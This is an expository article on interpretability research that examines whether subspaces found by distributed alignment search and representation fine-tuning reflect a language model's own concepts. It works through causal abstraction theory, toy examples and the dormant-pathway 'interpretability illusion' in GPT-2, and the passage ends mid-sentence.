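# Do subspaces learned by intervention training correspond to a model's own concepts?

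## How a learned intervention on hidden states works

Intervention training is a family of methods for studying and adapting language models. A researcher freezes a trained model's weights and trains a small function that changes some of the numbers the model computes between input and output. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain in human terms what happens inside a network, use these functions to test where a model keeps a given piece of information. Others use them to fine-tune models with little compute. In either case, the function usually acts on a subspace, a flat slice of the space of the model's internal states. When changing that subspace changes the output as intended, researchers disagree about whether training has found where the model stores a concept, such as a price being above a limit. Training might equally have created a new way to steer the output.

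### Hidden states and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that revise them. The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. It is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, that space has 4,096 dimensions.

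Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the layers in terms of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every position. Each layer has two blocks, and each block takes the current sum as its input and adds its own output to it. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state x by a matrix W_in, which gives a longer list of numbers, and applies a non-linear function g to every entry of that list. The results are the activations of the block's neurons. A second matrix, W_out, then brings them back to the width of the residual stream:

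MLP(x) = W_out g(W_in x)

W_out, the down-projection, maps a wider space onto a narrower one, so different patterns of neuron activity can produce the same output. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

### Why researchers look for directions

This design doesn't require a concept to sit in a single neuron. Many researchers expect a concept to lie along a direction, a one-dimensional subspace, so that the further the state reaches along that line, the more of the concept is present. This idea, the linear representation hypothesis, goes back at least to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier networks assigned to words. Lee, Canby and colleagues recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the step from "king" to "queen"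 in these embeddings was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an essay in the online Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its current form and warned that it "isn't a trivial claim".

Researchers expect features to lie along directions because of what a layer can do in one step. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a non-linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can use its weights alone to pick out a feature that lies along a direction. A feature stored in a curved arrangement would take more than one step to recover. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that people often treat two statements as equivalent. One is that the network stores the feature as a direction, which implies that moving the state along that direction will alter behaviour.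 The other is that a linear readout can recover the feature, which implies only that a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, will find it.

There is decent evidence that models pass information this way. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into low-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out, in one case through a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2. But the hypothesis does not hold for every feature. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists exceptions, including days of the week that lie on a circle and numbers that lie on a spiral. It also shows that whether a representation looks linear can depend on which feature is tested. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or yours"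 reached 99%. Testing only the colours would have suggested that the network did not represent the board state linearly.

Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who makes such a claim to name the model, the location, the feature and the data, and to state whether the claim concerns how a representation forms or how it is used. A probe can show that a property is recoverable from the hidden state. Testing whether the rest of the network uses that property requires changing the state and observing the output.

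### Patching a subspace

The standard way to change a hidden state is an interchange intervention, also called patching. The researcher runs the model on a source input and saves a hidden state, then runs it on a base input, replaces the state at the same site with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. If the model would have answered "Italy" on the base input but now answers "France", the saved state carried something that affects the answer.

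Copying the entire state (whole-state patching) has no trained parts, and it is correspondingly blunt. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, call it a crude baseline, since a single state probably carries many variables at once, more of them than it has dimensions. To test one variable, the researcher wants to copy one slice and leave everything else alone. With b for the base state and s for the source state, the patched state is

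b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where r is the dimension of the subspace and d is the number of entries in the hidden state. Its rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Rb and Rs are the coordinates of the two states inside the subspace, and Rᵀ converts the difference between these coordinates back into a change to the full state.

In a two-dimensional example, let the base state be (2, 1), the source state (5, 3), and R the single direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

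- The base coordinate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.
- The source coordinate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4.
- The difference is 3.4, and 3.4 times the direction is (2.04, 2.72).
- Adding this to the base gives the patched state, (4.04, 3.72).

The patched state has the source's value, 5.4, along (0.6, 0.8). It keeps the base's value, −1.0, along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), where the source had −2.2. The result is a state that neither input produced. If R had as many rows as the state has entries, the formula would return s, which is whole-state patching.

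### Distributed alignment search

All of this requires knowing which direction to use. Early work mostly tried groups of neurons, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy network where that fails. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs coded as 0 or 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and its output is "true" when the two rotated numbers add up to more than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's p with the source's p should give "true". But copying the first neuron from source to base gives 0.60 + 0.94, which is less than 1.8, so the output stays "false". Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives "true", because the network stores p along a direction that combines both neurons, not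 in a single neuron.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds the rotation by training. It starts from a hypothesised algorithm. In their main experiment, a small network judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. The input (A, A, B, B) counts as true because both pairs match, and (A, B, C, D) also counts as true because neither pair matches. The hypothesis is that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

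The researcher next needs pairs of inputs, each made up of a base and a source. Suppose the base is (A, B, C, D), the source is (E, E, F, G), and the variable to swap is "the left pair matches". This variable is false in the base and true in the source. When the source's value replaces the base's, the algorithm has a matching left pair and a non-matching right pair, so it predicts "false", whereas the untouched network answers "true" for the base. The researcher runs the algorithm on many such pairs and records its prediction for each.

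Before training, the researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates to swap. For every pair, the method rotates both hidden states, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still describes the procedure this way. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed.

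The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the prediction. On the equality task, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. A rival hypothesis, that the layer stores only the identity of the first object, scored near chance (50%). These are the best of three runs, scored on the training data, so they are better evidence of how well a rotation can fit the hypothesis than of how well it would work on new inputs.

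A second experiment in the same paper shows that even a perfect score can leave the content of a subspace unclear. BERT, an older language model, was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues then trained another rotation inside that subspace, which split it almost perfectly (97 to 98% IIA) into parts that encode the identities of the two words. The subspace therefore held the two words' identities rather than the entailment relation, which later layers could still work out from them. The same attempt at splitting failed in the equality network, which is better evidence that that network computes the relation itself.

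In DAS, the researcher chooses the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns the size as well. It trains a soft mask over the rotated coordinates, which hardens into a yes-or-no choice of whether to swap each one.

With this version, Wu and colleagues moved from toy networks to Alpaca. They asked the model to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They then tested four algorithms that would each solve the task. The two that check the amount against one or both limits reached a peak IIA of 0.90 and 0.86. The other two, one based on the distance from the midpoint and one on the price bracket as a single unit, peaked at 0.70 and 0.72. When the researchers replaced the learned rotation with a random one as a control, the score at one of the best sites fell from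 0.83 to 0.53. A rotation trained on one price bracket worked just as well on a bracket not used in its training, which is hard to explain if training had only memorised which answers to flip.

Muratore and Mathis observe that IIA uses only the hypothesised algorithm's output after the swap, not its variables or steps. Two different algorithms that predict the same outputs under the same swaps would therefore get the same score.

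### From DAS to ReFT

Geiger, Wu and Christopher Potts, three of the five people behind DAS, were also among those who turned it into a way of adapting models. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, presents the step as a natural one. DAS had localised concepts well, and this suggested that "subspace representation interventions could also be a powerful tool for model control". The patch formula, the paper continues, "immediately suggests a way to control model generations via interventions". The best-known version of the method, LoReFT, edits a hidden state h as follows:

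h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is again a matrix with orthonormal rows, W is a second matrix of the same shape, and b is now a learned list of r constants rather than the base state. This formula differs from the patch formula in one term, with Wh + b replacing Rs, the source's coordinates in DAS. The paper calls this new term a "learned projected source" because LoReFT inserts a value learned through training, whereas DAS copies a value that the network computed on another input.

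In the earlier example, the state is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If training produces W = (1, 1) and b = 4, the inserted value is 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. The state's component along the direction is 2, so the intervention adds (7 − 2) times the direction, or (3, 4), and the edited state is (5, 5). The DAS patch took its value of 5.4 from an actual source text, but the learned intervention can insert a 7 even if no text produces that value.

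With the source input gone, the hypothesised algorithm drops out as well. LoReFT trains R, W and b on ordinary examples of the task, and the aim is simply to make the desired output more likely. A complete intervention consists of the editing function, the token positions where it applies and the layer, and a user can place several of them in one model. (The edited state is a linear function of h plus a constant, so one can also write the edit as a change to weights.)

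The method works as a way of adapting models. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, *ReFT* reports an average accuracy of 80.2% for LoReFT, against 74.7% for LoRA, a standard method that adds a trained low-rank matrix to frozen weight matrices. The number of parameters trained was 0.031% of the model's total for LoReFT and 0.826% for LoRA. On arithmetic problems, LoReFT scored lower than LoRA, 42.6% against 46.9%. *ReFT* places this work in the interpretability tradition and describes its contribution as showing how steering can be learned, "rather than being merely a post hoc analysis step".

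After DAS, researchers trained subspaces to isolate one attribute of an entity from its others, and used a second network to search over token positions. Muratore and Mathis replace the hypothesised algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. They take the expected answers from the frozen model itself. They train one subspace to work with both values taken from a source prompt and values requested by the investigator. With requested values, the intervention produced the requested answer in 94.8% of held-out cases. They treat finding a variable and controlling it as separate capabilities that each need their own test.

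### Discovery or construction

On the discovery reading, a successful intervention finds something that was already in the network. The network is frozen, so whatever responds to the patch was in its weights before the intervention was trained, and a rotation only describes the same state in other coordinates. In DAS, the inserted value also comes from the network. Wrong hypotheses score badly, as two of the four did in Alpaca, and good ones carry over to new inputs. Wu and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion, that an IIA of 100% would show that the method has found "a correct causal structure" in the network, even if other descriptions might be equally correct.

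On the construction reading, the result shows only that training picked a subspace because it moves the output. A frozen network responds to many changes in its state, including changes that no ordinary text would cause, and gradient descent is good at finding the useful ones. Muratore and Mathis note that a subspace can shift an output through a pathway unrelated to the feature it is supposed to carry. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), what passes the test may be "an expressive fit" rather than a mechanism of the model. Freezing the weights does not rule this out, since LoRA freezes them too and nobody takes a LoRA update for a discovery about the original model. This objection applies more strongly to LoReFT than to DAS, because LoReFT learns the inserted value along with the subspace. *ReFT* leaves open whether the method works because it "creates new causal pathways"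 or because it strengthens or weakens pathways that the model already had.

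## What it takes for a subspace to be the model's own concept

Whether training has found a concept the model already had or created a new way to steer it depends on what "the model's own concept" means. The phrase covers at least six claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the next. Each claim can be stated for a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and a subspace at one layer and token position.

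- The property is decodable if a simple classifier that sees only the state's coordinates in the subspace can predict it on held-out inputs.
- The subspace is effective if replacing those coordinates changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.
- The network uses the subspace natively if, when nobody intervenes, the coordinates vary with the property on ordinary inputs and later layers compute the output from that variation.
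- The subspace is selective if replacing its coordinates leaves the input's other properties, and the outputs that depend on them, as they were.
- The result is general if it holds on inputs that played no part in choosing the subspace.
- The subspace is unique if no other subspace at that site passes the same tests, and stable if a second training run of the same network produces it again.

Researchers in other fields make similar distinctions. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) ask whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. For example, the signal leaving the retina carries the identity of the object in view, but that identity is not easy to read out until the signal is processed further. A rat's brain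 could hold the texture of a maze's walls in a readable form even if knowing the texture doesn't help the rat find food. Baker and colleagues don't pick one of these criteria as the correct definition of representation, because different research projects need different ones.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for representation in language models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, paraphrase them as information, use and misrepresentation. Misrepresentation means that a researcher can patch in a state from another input and predictably make the model treat the current input as having a property it lacks. This is close to what an interchange intervention does. Harding ties use to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models*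 (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general.

### Cases that separate the claims

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a thought experiment that separates decodability from effect. They take a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly and add one neuron, which reads −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights. Gender is perfectly decodable from it, and changing it does nothing. (Such a direction, which varies with the input but which nothing downstream reads, is a disconnected direction.)

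The same neuron can also be part of a subspace that changes the output when patched but that the network does not normally use. Suppose another direction in the layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Its coordinate is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", and the verb becomes plural when the coordinate is above zero. If we patch along the diagonal between this direction and the gender neuron, with "the woman" as the source and "the man" as the base, both coordinates increase by 1. The number coordinate is then +0.5, so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The subject's gender now appears to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender to determine number.

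Sutter and colleagues explain this by distinguishing each feature's input side, which determines its value, from its output side, which determines its effect. The diagonal combines the input side of one feature with the output side of another.

They found a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible algorithm for this includes a variable for carrying the one. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a two-dimensional subspace that seems to hold this variable. A successful patch from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81. But the model can evidently add without this subspace, since deleting it only lowered accuracy to 98.8%, against an average of 99.1% for deleting random two-dimensional subspaces.

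Native use is also the hardest of the six claims to define. Sutter and colleagues say that the two directions in such a pair must "operate independently" in the model. They admit that this is hard to make precise, but offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient. Either the two features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction does not move the other's decision boundary.

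A model can natively use a subspace that isn't selective. In the toy network for "p and q" that rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, the first neuron holds mostly p and some q. The network uses this neuron on every input, but copying it from a source with a different q disturbs q as well as p.

A selective subspace isn't necessarily general either. A network could add small numbers through one subspace and large numbers through another, and a patch trained only on small sums would seem to work until it was tested on large ones. Researchers guard against this by testing on examples that differ from the training data. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a private test set with names and objects that do not occur in its public data.

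Even a fully general result may not be unique. If a direction that no downstream component uses is added to a successful subspace, the larger subspace passes all the same output tests. The result can also differ between training runs. If a second run rotates the toy network's inputs by 70 degrees instead of 20, p is still present but lies along a different direction.

Uniqueness and stability matter less than the other claims for whether a concept is the model's own. A model could store a price in two places and use both, and two models could use the same concept but encode it along different directions. If a subspace is not unique or stable, though, we cannot call it "the" subspace for the concept.

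### Information that a model holds but does not need

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argued early on that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it. They studied six linguistic properties, including parts of speech and phrase boundaries, in BERT, a model trained to predict masked words from the surrounding text. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the hidden states and deleted the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited states.

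In the last layer, with all words visible, a probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, compared with 59% for guessing. Deleting this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before deletion and 94.2% (starts) and 94.3% (ends) after. Deleting information about coarse part-of-speech labels cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

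The result for grammatical dependencies is weaker than some of the others. Deleting 738 directions to remove them reduced word prediction accuracy to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the damage came from the number of directions deleted. A finding that a property is "not used" also applies only to the site tested. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and deleted information about phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, prediction did get somewhat worse. They also warn that the method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and that it may delete other properties that correlate with the target.

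A deletion test can also miss real use. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that when several causes are each sufficient for an effect, removing one of them does not change the effect. Networks can also compensate for deleted parts, as Sutter and colleagues caution about their own addition result. A harmless deletion is therefore good but not conclusive evidence against native use.

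### What causal abstraction requires

The theory behind DAS makes some of these claims mathematically exact. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the network and the hypothesised algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The network's variables are its neurons, and the algorithm's are things like "the left pair matches".

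An alignment gives every variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables. The groups may not overlap, and network variables outside them drop out of the account. For each group there is also a map that translates the numbers in it into a value of the algorithm's variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the alignment covers,

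τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and Solve gives the values of all variables once a model has run. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result with τ. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention with ω and runs the algorithm. Both sides must give the same value for every variable in the algorithm, including the intermediate ones.

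A subspace usually combines the activations of several neurons, so it cannot be a group in this sense. The theory therefore first applies a reversible change of coordinates, such as a rotation, that makes the subspace a set of coordinates. The algorithm must then be a constructive abstraction of the network in its new coordinates. The alignment is essential because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not by itself determine where in the network each variable is represented.

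Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the relation holds perfectly. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it solves the equality task from the first DAS experiments. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The equation holds for the swaps in every combination.

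For the intermediate variables, the researcher builds the translation map by running both models on every input and pairing the network's state with the algorithm's value. If two inputs produce the same state in a group but different values in the algorithm, the abstraction fails. The group's state must therefore determine the variable's value, which is a strict form of decodability, although the decoder may be complicated. The equation also requires effectiveness, and selectivity with respect to the algorithm's other variables. It does not constrain properties that the algorithm leaves out.

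The list does not include native use. The patched values must come from states that real inputs produce, but the patch can affect the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. This is why Sutter and colleagues call matching behaviour under intervention necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature. IIA is a weaker test still, because it compares only outputs and averages over a chosen set of swaps.

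### What causal abstraction leaves open

One open choice is which inputs to test. Exact abstraction is all-or-nothing and trained networks rarely satisfy it, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. To use it, a researcher must choose a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a way to summarise the scores. The same subspace can score well under one distribution and badly under another. Geiger and colleagues want this flexibility because an explanation may need to be perfect on inputs that matter for safety but can be less accurate on others.

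The theory doesn't specify which alignment maps to allow either. Geiger and colleagues worry that allowing only linear maps would rule out real structure, and they treat each way of dividing up a network as an empirical hypothesis. But some limit is necessary, because an alignment always exists if the maps are unrestricted, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the choice of maps to the question of what makes a state a representation. Many philosophers answer that question by looking at both what causes the state and what the state causes. Restricting the maps on that basis would take native use into account again, but the equation doesn't supply such a restriction.

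Several hypotheses can also be true of a network at once, and often this is harmless. For example, Geiger and colleagues give correct descriptions of the bubble sort algorithm at several levels of detail, from every comparison, to the state of the list after each pass, to just the sorted result. Similarly, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

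When several hypotheses fit the same network, it is a problem if they are rivals rather than coarser and finer versions of one account. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms could each reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in the same network, and that a single algorithm could reach it with several different subspaces. In such cases, a perfect score isn't enough to determine which variable the network computes, or where.

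### Two variables that are always equal

A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, reduces the problem to a few variables. A model has two inputs, X1 and X2. X1 determines an intermediate variable X3, which determines the output X5, and X2 has no influence on the output. The inputs are restricted to (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

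The proposed abstraction is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines Y3. Y2 stands for X3 and Y3 for the output, but Y1 stands for the wrong input, X2. The abstraction still passes the intervention test. On input (0, 0), setting X3 to 1 gives an output of 1 while X2 stays at 0, which translates to (0, 1, 1) in the chain. Setting Y2 to 1 directly also gives (0, 1, 1). The error appears only on an input like (1, 0), where the model outputs 1 but the chain, which starts from X2, predicts 0.

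One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any abstraction of a model, one can construct a second model that matches the original on all the old inputs but departs from the abstraction on a new one. The author agreed and called this unsurprising, but objected that the abstraction gets the mechanism wrong even on the two inputs where its predictions are right. Another commenter wanted to allow explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, as long as they state the condition, here X1 = X2. The author answered that adding the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the chain a good explanation of the mechanism.

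The author has the stronger argument if the aim is to find the model's own concept. But the ambiguity is easier to resolve inside a network than one would expect from the puzzle. Suppose X1 and X2 are two coordinates of a hidden state. A probe can't tell them apart, but a researcher can change one without the other, even if no text ever does. Patching X2 alone leaves the output unchanged, so X2 fails the test of effect.

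A trained rotation can also select the diagonal between X1 and X2. Since the two always agree, all the variation in the data lies along that diagonal. Patching the diagonal moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), while patching X1 alone moves it to (1, 0). Both patches flip the output, so both directions score 100%. Native use requires a direction that ordinary inputs vary and the network reads, but here ordinary inputs vary the diagonal while the network reads X1. Only interventions or inputs that separate X1 from X2 can show that the output depends on X1 alone.

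### Whether models have discrete concepts at all

All six claims assume that there is a definite variable to look for. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions whether this is true in general. It accepts that there is good evidence for a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that models represent many features as directions. The strong version is that models represent all or nearly all features this way. People often combine it with a separate assumption, that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own.

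Part of the doubt is about what counts as one concept. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. A model could represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a method that looks for enough directions may report nine, one for each combination. Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation, like a loop counter in a program. A direction's role can also depend on context. In small Pythia models, the essay's author found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but many seemed to have a more specific role in the texts that activated them most.

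The other part concerns knowledge that a system has without storing it anywhere. The essay takes this idea, called tacit representation, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may choose a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, and may have no internal state that holds the reason. Likewise, a network could use a collection of circuits and rules of thumb to follow the rule for how a knight moves, without any variable that represents the rule.

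This matters for DAS because the researcher names the variable before training starts. If a network's knowledge of some rule is tacit, DAS might still find a subspace where interventions change the answers as the rule predicts. Finding one would not show that the network has a variable for the rule.

If there is no fixed stock of concepts, the question "is this the model's own concept?" has no general answer. A researcher can still ask whether, for a given range of inputs and at a given level of precision, the steps of the proposed algorithm match the steps of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness and contrast it with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only matching outputs. They accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it, but they hold that explanations can still be right or wrong about the network's internal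 steps. On this view uniqueness matters much less, because several descriptions may be equally good. Native use, selectivity and generality remain testable, and a subspace that a researcher has merely learned to intervene on can still fail all three tests.

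## How a patch can open a pathway the model does not use

A trained patch can produce the intended change in a model's output through a subspace that the model does not otherwise use. The diagonal between a gender neuron and the direction for verb number was an invented example, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found real cases in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, presents the best-known objection to DAS. They argue that when researchers train a subspace for its effect on the output, the patch can create a variable "by activating a dormant pathway" instead of locating one the model already uses. Geiger, the first author of the DAS paper, then co-wrote the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The same experiments also used DAS to find a direction that passed every check,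 so the objection is not a reason to abandon the method.

### Half disconnected, half dormant

With b and s again standing for the base and source states, a patch along a single direction v of length one gives

b + (v·s − v·b) v

where v·s is the source's coordinate along v and v·b is the base's. For the patch to change the output as intended, the two coordinates must differ, because otherwise the patch adds nothing. Moving the state along v must also be able to affect the output. A direction that the model uses natively has both properties. But Makelov and colleagues point out that v can also get each property from a different, unrelated direction.

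The difference between the coordinates can come from a disconnected direction u that separates the two inputs, as the gender neuron does. The effect on the output can come from a dormant direction w, which could change the output but has the same value on both inputs. A subspace is disconnected if changing its value never changes the output. It is dormant if setting it to values from ordinary inputs barely changes the output, but setting it to some other value would change the output substantially.

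Now let u and w be perpendicular, each of length one, and let v = (u + w)/√2. Since w·s equals w·b, the base and the source differ along v only because they differ along u:

v·s − v·b = (u·s − u·b)/√2

The patch adds this multiple of v to the base state. Because v contains w with a weight of 1/√2, the state moves along w by

(u·s − u·b)/2

The patch shifts the activation along w, which later layers respond to, by half the difference between the source and the base along u. Patching either direction alone would have no effect, because later layers ignore u and the source and base have the same value along w.

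The patch is strongest when v mixes u and w equally. If v = u cos α + w sin α, the movement along w is cos α sin α times the difference along u, and that product peaks at one half when α is 45 degrees. Training that rewards a larger effect should therefore produce a direction with roughly equal parts of u and w, which an experiment can check.

### A network with three neurons

The smallest example is a network that copies its input to its output. It multiplies the input x by the weights (1, 0, 1), which gives the hidden state (x, 0, x). It then multiplies the three entries by the output weights (0, 2, 1) and adds the products, which gives x. The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first neuron also holds x, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The second neuron has an output weight of 2 but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant.

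A base input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (0.71, 0.71, 0), the base's coordinate is 0.71 and the source's is 3.54. Multiplying the difference, 2.83, by the direction gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base state gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

| Part copied from the source | Patched state | Output |
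|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second neurons together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal patch gives the same output as patching the third neuron, and it does so for every pair of inputs, so both would reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Yet after the diagonal patch the third neuron still holds 1, the base's value. The extra 4 comes from the second neuron, which holds a 2 that no input could have produced. (The match is exact because the output weight of 2 makes up for the loss of half the difference. With a weight of 1, the output would be 3.)

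Copying the first and second neurons together has no effect, even though the plane they span contains the diagonal. This copies the source's actual values, 5 and 0, so the dormant neuron stays at 0. The diagonal patch has an effect only because it forces the two neurons into a combination of values that never occurs without intervention.

### The null-space test

In a transformer's MLP blocks, disconnected directions are easy to identify from the weights alone. Each MLP block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and the down-projection W_out converts their activations into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space, three quarters of the total, must therefore map to zero. These directions form the null space of W_out. The neurons affect the rest of the model only through W_out, so no change inside the null space can reach the output.

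Makelov and colleagues turn this into a test for any trained direction in an MLP block. The researcher splits the direction into its null-space component and the remainder, patches along the remainder alone, and compares the effect with that of the full patch. If the remainder varies with the concept in the model's own activations, most of the effect should remain. If most of the effect disappears, the patch relied on activation differences that do not affect the rest of the model.

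Measuring how widely ordinary inputs spread along each part also helps to interpret the result, since a dormant part should barely separate the two classes of input. It also helps to measure the effect of patching the entire block, which transfers the source's real activations without any training.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 Small

The main experiment uses indirect object identification. The prompt mentions that Mary and John went to a store, then begins a second clause in which John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model has to complete it with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. It relies mostly on attention heads, the parallel units within each attention block. Counting the 12 layers from 0, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. This signal mainly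 encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the name that is not repeated and copy it. The MLP block of layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, and the earlier analysis found that it contributes little to the task.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes the order of the names. They ran it once on the neuron activations of the layer 8 MLP and once on the residual stream after layer 8. They trained on several hundred pairs of prompts. Half the pairs had the same two names in both prompts, and half had four different names. The objective was to raise the score of the name that would be correct if the order had come from the source. The test set used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not occur in training.

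In the test pairs, the base and the source differ only in which name comes first, so a successful patch makes the model answer "John" where "Mary" is correct. The main metric is based on the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated name:

fractional decrease = 1 − (difference after the patch) / (difference before the patch)

A value of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means the two names are tied. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, and a negative value means the patch increased the correct name's lead. Without a patch, the logit difference averages between 3.3 and 3.5, or odds of around 30 to 1 for the correct name. The second metric is the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the wrong name.

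| What the patch copies | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

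The MLP direction fails the null-space test. Patching along it removes almost half of the logit difference, but the effect falls to 13.5% when the part of the direction that provably cannot affect the output is left out. Copying all of the MLP's activations, including the coordinate along the trained direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

Other measurements fit the derivation. The part inside the null space has a length of about 0.65 and the part outside about 0.75, close to the predicted 0.71 each. Ordinary prompts with the two name orders lie much further apart along the part inside than along the part outside. The match is imperfect, because the part outside scored 13.5% and would have scored 0% if it were truly dormant. The MLP's output along the direction that the name movers read depends only weakly on name order without the patch, but strongly and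 with the opposite sign after it.

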